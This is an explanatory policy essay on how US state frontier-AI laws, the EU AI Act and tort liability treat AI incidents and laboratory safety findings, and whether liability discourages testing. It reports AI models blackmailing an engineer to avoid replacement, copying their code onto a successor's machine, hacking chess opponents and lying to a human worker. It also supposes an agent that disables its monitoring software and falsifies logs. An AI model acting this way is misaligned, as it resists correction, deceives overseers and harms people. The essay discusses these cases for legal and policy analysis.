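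None of the three state laws lets private people sue over a failure to report an incident or follow a safety framework. Only the state can seek penalties, so even someone injured by an unreported incident would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reproduces the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

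- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm Freshfields distinguishes two reporting duties that depend on this definition. The first applies to *high-risk* AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. The Act's original timetable started this duty on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. The second duty is the one that matters for frontier developers. It requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and it has applied to new models since August 2025.

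Blackmail in a staged test produces none of the four outcomes, so it is not a serious incident. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft reporting guidance, adds that the Act imposes no duty to report an "incident" that is not serious. But if a model exposed a real executive's affair, that might lead to a breach of his privacy rights, which could make the event a serious incident even if he suffered no physical harm. California's law would not require a report of it.

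The Act gives laboratory findings more weight before an incident occurs. Developers must evaluate systemic-risk models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which offers one way to comply with these duties. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign the Code must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model and run light evaluations throughout its life. If the light evaluations give worrying results, developers must investigate further or carry out a full assessment. If they conclude that a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. They report the process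 to the AI Office.

The Code requires every signatory to assess certain risks, including loss of control, so a blackmail result would be relevant evidence. A staged demonstration can therefore lead to a legal duty to test more or add protections, even though nobody has been hurt. The main weakness is that developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company can also reject the Code and try to show that it complies with the Act another way.

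Signatories to the Code must track possible warning signs as well as harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information is often scattered and easily lost. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that signatories should monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases. Once a serious incident occurs, they have 2 to 15 days to report it, depending on its severity. The Code therefore encourages companies to record near misses, but generally does not require them to report these to the authorities.

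The Commission has stronger powers than any American agency in this area. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. None of the three American laws comes as close to letting officials act on a laboratory finding alone.

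These rules would not have covered Claude Opus 4 at first. It was released about ten weeks before the duties began to apply to new models, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### Two cases under the four laws

Suppose a developer finds that a model it is about to release will blackmail a fictional executive in a staged test. Suppose also that an AI agent doing routine engineering work inside the company turns off the software that monitors it and falsifies its activity logs. No one asked the agent to do this or was testing whether it would, and employees notice before anyone is hurt.

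| Law | Status in December 2026 | Staged blackmail | Unprompted deception in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No incident report; a public summary if it is part of a catastrophic risk assessment | Report within 15 days if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
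| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California, but an auditor may see unpublished results | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act, for a developer that has signed the Code | Duties apply to new models since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | No incident report; the developer must consider the result in its risk assessment and may have to add safeguards | No serious incident unless one of the four harmful outcomes follows; the developer may have to reassess the model |

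The staged result has more effect in Europe, where it can oblige a developer to change a model. The unprompted incident is more likely to reach the authorities quickly in the United States, because the American laws count deception, and only deception, as an incident even when it causes no harm. Reporting still depends heavily on how the company judges "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer might reasonably say that falsified logs on a minor engineering task do not raise the risk of 50 deaths. An official might reply that an agent that can hide from its monitors could do something much worse later.

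### Enforcement and federal law

New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws. California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January, and the Commission has had its main powers since August, but it is unclear whether either has punished a developer under these rules. California's attorney general relied mainly on older laws when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in November. Those laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not, such as making a company give up its profits.

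The public may learn little from the incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its first annual summary of anonymised, combined figures is due on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with officials, but it may also prevent a reported incident from leading to the kind of publicity or lawsuits that followed the Hugging Face intrusion.

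Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

When Illinois acted in July 2026, Congress had not passed a comparable law. Pritzker said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to do so (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national framework without federal action. All three laws let developers meet some of their duties by complying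 with federal rules that are at least as strict, but Illinois will accept such rules only if they also require independent audits.

### What prompted these laws?

SB 53 originated in Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

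Their report on frontier AI policy came out in June 2025. In a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the experts warned that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviour to get around human oversight, a danger that researchers had studied mainly in the laboratory. They also compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and wanted AI companies to share their internal research with policymakers and outside experts. On this view, a company's test results are valuable because they may reveal a danger before victims can prove it in court.

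The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used laboratory evidence more directly in its September analysis. It described four examples of models trying to evade or deceive people in research settings:

- GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to be visually impaired.
- A model that was due for replacement put its own code on the computer intended for the new version.
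- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponents.
- Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

The committee also cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It acknowledged that the deceptive behaviour had appeared only in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger, but still found the results concerning. The blackmail experiment was therefore part of the case for the law, although the law does not require companies to report such experiments as incidents.

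This is good evidence that laboratory findings reached lawmakers, but weaker evidence that the findings caused the law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, four months before Anthropic disclosed the blackmail, and he had proposed SB 1047 the year before. Expert warnings and rapid progress in AI had already created support for legislation. Anthropic also backed SB 53, partly because common rules would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety.

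Injuries played a much smaller part. The committee mentioned real harms such as deepfakes and biased systems, but it treated the catastrophic risks as possibilities. California's official findings describe hacking, biological attacks and loss of control that advanced AI could cause, and cite no injured person. New York's findings likewise concern capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks. The Illinois sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of a responsibility to "confront the catastrophic risks", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

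The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the blackmail experiment. The Act's rules on systemic risk cover "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm. The later Code of Practice cites the *precautionary principle*, under which authorities may act on a serious risk before the science is complete.

These laws show that legislators can act on a danger before it harms anyone. But the American versions are weak, perhaps partly because their supporters could not point to a victim when industry asked for changes. California's companion chatbot law, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, followed the deaths of several teenagers and lets an injured person sue the company for damages.

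## Do laboratory findings matter in court later, and does liability discourage them?

Nobody can sue over a staged demonstration by itself. But if a similar model later hurts someone, the injured person's lawyers can use the experiment as evidence. Developers know this when they decide what to test and publish, so liability may discourage research that could reveal a danger early.

### From a published result to a trial

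In a negligence case, an earlier test can show that the company should have foreseen the harm. In a product liability case, it can show that the company knew of a danger and should have warned people, or that a safer design already existed. It can also support a claim for *punitive damages*, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. These usually require proof that the defendant acted deliberately or consciously disregarded a serious risk, so evidence of what the company knew is especially useful.

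Florida is using OpenAI's own published findings in its suit against the company. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University, allegedly after ChatGPT had answered his questions about guns and about when the student union was busiest. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General quoted the 2023 report to argue that OpenAI had known of the danger for years.

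If the case reaches a jury, the sentence would help with some parts of Florida's case much more than others.

| What Florida would have to prove | What the 2023 sentence adds | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was foreseeable | OpenAI expected that its model might advise criminals | Proof that it should have foreseen violence of this kind |
| OpenAI should have warned people | It knew of the danger two years before the shooting | Proof that a warning would have made a difference |
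| A safer design existed | Very little, since the sentence describes a problem and not a solution | Evidence of a workable alternative |
| OpenAI consciously disregarded the risk | It was aware of the risk | Proof that its precautions were grossly inadequate |
| ChatGPT contributed to the deaths | Nothing | Evidence about the gunman and his conversations |

OpenAI could reply that the report was about an earlier model and that the same passage described training meant to prevent such answers. It could also say that it had disclosed the problem, but that is a weak answer to the claim about warnings because few ordinary users read technical reports. Even a warning to users would not have protected the gunman's victims, though a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT could have acted on one.

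The published admission may matter most for punitive damages. Florida law normally requires a plaintiff to produce some evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct before adding a claim for them, and the state has so far only reserved the right to add one. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had recommended. Together with those recommendations, the admission could help Florida meet this initial requirement.

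### Fictional teenagers and missing tests

Florida relies on staged demonstrations too. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. In another study, a psychiatrist at Boston University tested chatbots with scenarios about troubled teenagers. In 90% of cases they supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. The teenagers in both studies were fictional, like Kyle Johnson, but Florida cites the results to argue that ChatGPT's design is at best reckless. The complaint also includes real deaths, and the studies help show that the conversations before those deaths were not isolated incidents.

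Both studies came out in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died, so they cannot show what OpenAI knew while he was alive. His parents' best test result has the same limitation. It comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report also published that August, which included scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations.

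In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines infer from these figures that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the model for long conversations. The figures are therefore better evidence that OpenAI tested poorly than that it knew of the risk. To prove that it knew, the parents cite a blog post from the day they sued, in which OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI did not say in the post when it learned this, but the parents may be able to establish the date from internal documents.

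OpenAI uses its tests in its defence. According to Ramakrishnan, the company told the court that GPT-4o had passed state-of-the-art testing on users' mental health, as its public scorecard showed. A jury might therefore have to decide whether the perfect score shows that OpenAI took care or that the test was too easy.

The Raines also use performance figures to argue that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI had advertised that its moderation tool could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, and the Raines say the tool flagged 377 of Adam's messages. They argue that OpenAI could have ended these conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted text. But the tool gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero, and OpenAI could use that to argue that automatic detection was less reliable than the advertised accuracy suggests.

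Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the family's amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The change is based mainly on a company decision rather than a test result, since the parents allege that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule that had required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm.

Other plaintiffs rely on warnings from inside the company. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes safety researchers' complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" as evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot was dangerous. The quote is better evidence of the company's priorities than of any particular danger. In his *Amended Complaint* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin argues that his injuries were the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to cut safety testing short. He also alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause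 some users depression and psychosis. These two claims are in tension because a company that skips a test may not learn what it would have shown.

A court has already given some weight to a warning of this kind. In *Garcia*, Google employees had allegedly worried in 2021, drawing on an academic paper, that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Judge Conway held that this allegation could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that she could not yet consider what either company had done about the problem since 2021. The objection is fair, and that evidence might have changed the result later, but the case settled first.

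### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits like these can give developers a reason not to investigate. A company that makes a dangerous product already has commercial reasons to avoid finding or publishing bad news. Liability adds another, because every test report might help a future plaintiff prove that the product can cause harm and that the company knew it. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. A company can also use careful testing to defend itself, as OpenAI does, but it has to weigh that benefit against the risk of creating evidence for plaintiffs.

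Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive for decades. Ramakrishnan considers it more worrying in AI because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover the risks. Few people elsewhere have the expertise or access to the models. In many other industries, regulators require testing, which partly offsets the fear of lawsuits. California and the EU now apply some of that pressure to AI, though companies still choose many of their own tests.

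Strict liability would remove part of the problem. If a company has to pay whether or not it was careless, evidence of carelessness no longer affects ordinary compensation. But that evidence can still lead to punitive damages, and a jury angry about what the company knew may award more for pain and suffering.

But strict liability makes evidence of causation more damaging to the company, because the victim needs to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that must choose between running a model on its own servers and publishing the model's weights for anyone to download. The servers would keep logs that could help the victims of a cyberattack prove which model the attacker had used. If the attacker used a downloaded model instead, the victims may never find out which one it was.

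The table applies hypothetical numbers to his example, for an attack that does $100 million of damage.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that victims can prove which model the attacker used | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a jury finds the release careless | 30% | 80% |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $60 million | $20 million |
| Expected payment under negligence | $18 million | $16 million |

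Under strict liability, the developer saves $40 million by choosing the release that leaves less evidence. Under negligence it saves only $2 million, because a jury is more likely to find that release careless. Companies still have a reason to avoid creating evidence under either rule, especially evidence of fault under negligence and evidence of causation under strict liability.

Liability can also lead to disclosure. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have a reason to investigate how a company made its decisions, and private lawyers have helped uncover defects that led to car recalls. The risk of lawsuits may therefore make a developer publish less voluntarily, but the developer may have to disclose more once it is sued.

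### Can the law reward testing?

One reply to Ramakrishnan is that refusing to test can itself be negligent. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had developed asbestosis and cancer. The court held that manufacturers have a duty to test their products and that the law treats them as having an expert's knowledge of the dangers. An AI developer could not safely rely on ignorance under that rule. The Raines similarly argue that OpenAI should have tested longer conversations.

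A plaintiff would still have to show that the missing test would have prevented her injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this a serious obstacle because it may be impossible to know what the test would have found or whether the company would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules in such cases. For example, many judges presume that a consumer would have followed a proper warning if the company had given one. In 1998 a federal appeals court went further, holding that when a careless act raises the chance of a particular kind of accident and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

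These rules give companies less reason to avoid testing, but a company may still prefer not to test, because without a bad result a plaintiff has to argue that the company should have known of the danger instead of showing that it knew.

Legislatures can also require disclosure, as California, New York, Illinois and the EU now do in part, or limit how plaintiffs can use what is disclosed. American law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence in damages suits, although they can use the underlying facts. A 2005 statute gives similar protection to hospitals' internal safety analyses but not to patients' medical records. A law for AI could likewise shield a company's analysis of a test while giving plaintiffs access to the raw results. Broader protection would encourage candour but deny victims evidence they needed.

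Courts generally exclude evidence of a repair made after an accident if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that fear of a lawsuit does not stop companies from fixing things. But California's highest court has allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. A Californian injured by Claude Opus 4 might therefore be able to use improvements in later Claude models to prove a design defect, but not to prove negligence.

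### Have developers published less?

There is some evidence that AI companies have become less open, but little that links the change to lawsuits. In a transparency index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. The index also covers many subjects besides safety tests, such as training data, which companies may keep secret because of competitors or copyright suits.

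Companies have continued to publish embarrassing results. OpenAI released the 73.5% score about ten months after Garcia had sued Character Technologies. In October 2026, with dozens of suits pending against OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed Claude's misconduct on real websites. Liability has not stopped all such disclosures, but these examples cannot show how many other tests companies cancelled or kept private, which is what worries Ramakrishnan.

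### Making liability apply earlier

Several scholars and campaigners have proposed ways to make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe bankrupts them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the episode shows that a more capable system with the same flaw might do something far worse. Weil would make the developer pay for that larger risk as well.

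Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is:

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

The developer could never pay for the catastrophe itself. To make it take that risk into account, a court would have to add the following to the award for the smaller accident:

$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion

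A test that helped a court estimate either probability could therefore greatly affect the award. This approach would make laboratory findings count before a disaster happens, but it would also give companies a much stronger reason not to produce such estimates.

Courts would probably need to change their approach to allow awards of this size. The $1 billion is a hundred times the compensation in the example, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, which makes it difficult to punish a defendant for endangering everybody. Weil's proposal also requires an early injury to serve as a warning, so the award would come too late if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

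Weil (2025) also argues for strict liability in *The Case for AI Liability*. He thinks courts applying negligence ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was texting, and seldom ask whether the trip was worth its risks. They might similarly check whether an AI developer used standard safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing out that a drug company can be negligent just for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use.

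Another proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group. It would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable if a model caused at least one of these harms:

- more than 100 deaths
- serious injury to more than 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

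A court could count the harm from one event or add up harm over 12 months, so separate deaths might together reach the threshold. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that its AI had acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm.

The bill would help victims but would do the least for early warnings, because it requires a catastrophe, not just a first injury. It also has the problem Shavell described, that an injurer may be unable to pay for the harm, although a wealthy developer might still take more care in advance.

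Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages to encourage companies to discover and disclose harm. A company that lost an injury suit would pay more if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so, or if it had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such experts could be personally liable. The extra damages would apply only after a victim had won, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough. He also warns that a company facing ruinous claims might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

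Compulsory insurance could have an effect before anybody is hurt. A law could forbid developers from releasing a powerful model without it, and insurers could charge more for models with worrying test results. Developers would have a financial reason to fix problems that had appeared only in the laboratory. But they might hide bad results to get a lower premium, so insurers would need access to the model or results from an independent tester.

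Nuclear power is the usual precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than it covers, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, far less than the losses some people fear from AI. Insurers also have long experience with reactors and can inspect them, but they have little data on AI accidents. Ramakrishnan cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance alone cannot make AI safe.

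| Proposal | Must someone suffer harm first? |
|---|---|
| Punitive damages for larger risks | Yes, though a modest injury could be enough |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Yes, on a very large scale |
| Extra damages for failing to investigate | Yes, and the victim must win |
| Compulsory insurance | Not for the duty to buy it or for the premium, but usually for a payout |

### The case against wider liability

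In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that software has driven American growth partly because it has been hard to sue over. He notes that the United States has also limited liability for other innovations, such as COVID vaccines and rocket launches. Judges and juries built much of modern product liability without a legislative vote, so he expects even a carefully limited rule for AI to expand over time. He also compares tort law to a casino where a few lucky plaintiffs win large awards.

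Ball agrees with Ramakrishnan that liability does little to prevent catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of planning for them. He suggests that companies could receive protection from lawsuits if they accepted a regulator's rules or followed recognised best practices. If those practices included testing, a laboratory result could matter before anyone was injured, and a company would have less reason to fear what it found. But a company could also be protected while following lax standards, which would leave its victims without compensation.

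Ball's more experimental idea is for AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risks of each use. A florist might get generous protection from an AI company, while a hospital would bear more of the risk itself. In return, the company would be shielded from tort claims, but it would have to publish basic information about its models' safety and test results so that customers could judge the risks. Ball does not expect such contracts to deal with catastrophes, for which he suggests collective insurance or technical standards.

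Contracts protect bystanders less well than customers. Weil points out that a dissatisfied customer can switch to another company, but a bystander harmed by a developer's model has no such power over the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but they would have no part in negotiating it. Weil also doubts that liability would stop useful innovation, because AI companies could still expect large profits after paying for the harm they caused.

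Goldman's concern about *Garcia* is that large companies may stop letting others use their models if the supplier of a model can be strictly liable for every app built on it. That could protect some users but leave fewer companies in control of the industry.

In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote together that a central task of regulation is to reduce uncertainty about the risks of advanced AI, and that at a minimum, regulation might require developers to disclose important facts about their riskiest activities. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan had called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He thought then that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he considered regulation urgent, partly because liability alone could discourage companies from looking for dangers.

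## How much of the difference is law, and how much psychology, evidence or politics?

The injury requirement explains why nobody can win damages over a staged demonstration, but not why officials who can act without a victim have often waited for one. The FTC could have questioned developers about blackmail in June 2025, and California's legislators could have made companies report it. Four other factors might explain this: people sympathise with identifiable victims, sudden events draw attention, real mishaps are better evidence, and victims have lawyers while the people whom prevention would save do not.

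### Sympathy for a known victim

When a child known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000 to help her. The thousands of children who die in car accidents each year attract far less generosity. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on the identifiable victim effect. In it, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university received $5 each for an unrelated survey and were then invited to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, while others saw a photograph of one girl and read about her. Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 if they saw the girl and $1.17 if they read the statistics. The lesson reduced donations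 for the girl to $1.36 but barely changed donations in response to the statistics, which averaged $1.26.

Whether the appeal used the girl or the statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations, leaving aside the influence of the lesson. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) later combined 41 studies and found a much smaller effect, a correlation of 0.05, or 0.25% of the variation. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a poor child.

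Maier and colleagues then repeated the Save the Children experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication, with an estimate of zero and a plausible range of up to 0.3% of the variation. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the 41 earlier studies, allowing for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002.

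Given these results, the effect is a weak general explanation of how officials behave, though a $5 donation is a poor model of a senator listening to a bereaved father. The experiments also compared real victims with other real victims, whereas Adam Raine was a real person and Kyle Johnson is fictional. People don't need a psychological bias to care more about a real death than a fictional threat.

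The effect would matter more if officials neglected people AI might hurt next year in favour of those it has allegedly hurt already. An earlier field experiment described by Small and colleagues comes closer to testing that choice. Donors gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity said it had already selected the family than when it said it would select one later, although neither group was told anything about the family. Warnings about mass casualties may be at a further disadvantage, since *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to attract less help. Given the failed replications, however, the house experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

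### Sudden events

Political scientists offer an explanation that depends less on sympathy. Thomas Birkland studies *focusing events*, which are rare and harmful, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. Such an event seems to prove that existing policy has failed. Campaigners can then offer a solution they had ready, but they have to hurry, because attention soon fades and opponents will try to delay the debate until people start thinking about costs.

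The intrusion into Hugging Face fits this description well, but the blackmail experiment does not, because it harmed nobody and happened in no particular place. The experiment is closer to what Birkland's predecessor John Kingdon called a symbol, something that catches on because it expresses a worry people already have. California's Assembly committee used it that way when it cited the experiment in support of a bill that was already several months old.

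Nobody can tell whether an event will focus attention until it has done so, which makes the theory easy to fit to any case afterwards. Birkland accepts this weakness, and he also calls his original account too mechanical in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). He now thinks an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but may equally change nothing.

The history of American drug regulation supports the revised version. In 1937 the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to seek approval before selling a new drug. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), Congress had favoured drug safety legislation for some time before the deaths. Regulators can also respond slowly to an accident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how a fire at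 the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led the regulator to start a research programme, which produced new fire safety rules in 1980.

Aviation is a partial exception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) traces compulsory certification to a 1926 law that industry leaders wanted because they thought aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. The government tightened those standards considerably after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. An industry that expects to benefit from rules can therefore help bring them about without a disaster, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it backed SB 53.

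### Better evidence

A careful official with no particular sympathy for victims might still respond more to real mishaps than to staged tests, because they are better evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous to its customers. Then either researchers provoke it into misconduct in a staged test, or it causes a mishap while a customer is using it. With the following hypothetical numbers, she should react much more strongly to the mishap.

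| What she learns | Chance of this if the model is dangerous | Chance of this if the model is safe | Her new estimate that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaved in a staged test | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| The model caused a mishap in ordinary use | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The staged test barely changes her mind because a safe model would often have failed it too. This is a fair criticism of the blackmail experiment, since the researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make misconduct more likely.

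A suicide is harder to interpret because ChatGPT has so many users that some would kill themselves even if it were perfectly safe. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine was already suicidal. If a safe model had a 40% chance of being linked to such a death, the official's estimate would rise only to 12%, less than after the staged test. Chat logs can make the evidence much stronger by showing what the chatbot told the user, but they rarely prove that the user would otherwise have lived.

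Laboratory research is better than real incidents for establishing causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time. When Anthropic's researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the AI models stopped blackmailing. An official who acts after a suicide but ignores a controlled experiment may not be following the better evidence.

### Organised interests

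The economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more effectively than a large group whose members each have little at stake. A lawyer who takes a third of a $10 million award earns about $3.3 million. A safety rule that prevented $100 million of harm would save Americans about 30 cents each on average. Few of them would campaign for 30 cents, and the people the rule would save from serious injury cannot know in advance who they are.

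Olson's argument applies to technology companies at least as well as to victims. Dickinson uses it in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) to explain why he expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. SB 53 fits his account. To satisfy opponents, the bill's supporters limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Interest-group politics thus produced the legal requirement of harm, so the legal and political explanations overlap in this case.

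The main evidence against this explanation is that people who want to prevent future harm do organise. Advocacy groups drafted a liability bill, sued five AI companies and lobbied for frontier AI laws. They had donors and staff, though no victim to represent. Olson's theory allows for this if a few people care enough to pay.

### Where the explanations disagree

All five explanations predict a strong response when AI harms a sympathetic teenager whose parents have a lawyer and a good claim, so other situations are better for telling the explanations apart.

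| Explanation | A staged demonstration comes before a body that needs no victim | A sympathetic victim has no legal claim | A victim has a claim but little publicity | A near miss happens in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | The body acts about as readily as after a mishap | No lawsuit | A lawsuit | A recall if the law covers defects, but no damages suit |
| Sympathy | Little action | Strong action outside the courts | Little action beyond any lawsuit | Little action |
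| Sudden events | Little action | Action if the event is sudden and widely known | Little action beyond any lawsuit | Action only if it is dramatic and public |
| Better evidence | Action if the test resembles ordinary use | Action if the case reveals a flaw in the system | Action if the evidence is good | Almost as much action as after an accident |
| Organised interests | Action if a strong lobby wants it | Little action unless victims or campaigners organise | A lawsuit if the likely award would pay a lawyer | Little action |

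Bodies that can act without a victim have a mixed record. Some companies added safeguards in 2025 after worrying test results, and the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to respond to such results. But the FTC and the state attorneys general did little about the blackmail study. The legal explanation therefore holds for only some of these bodies.

In 2023, fake, AI-generated nude images of girls circulated among students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. One 14-year-old said that more than 30 girls were affected, and she and her mother complained that victims had little legal recourse. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how the girl and her mother met lawmakers and campaigned in Washington. New Jersey promised a new law, and members of Congress from both parties reintroduced a bill against such images.

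Richards and colleagues found a similar pattern across 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. Incidents in which nobody knew who had made or used the AI system, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all entries but 29% of those with a recorded response. They suggest that the lack of recourse itself motivated people to demand new laws. If so, a missing legal channel can shift the response to legislators rather than prevent it. The evidence is thin because only 48 incidents had a recorded response, and most responses did not come from the companies involved.

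The same study contains a hint that the victim's power matters. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its AI systems harmed an organisation. Two cases prove very little, but sympathy for the victims would not obviously predict this difference.

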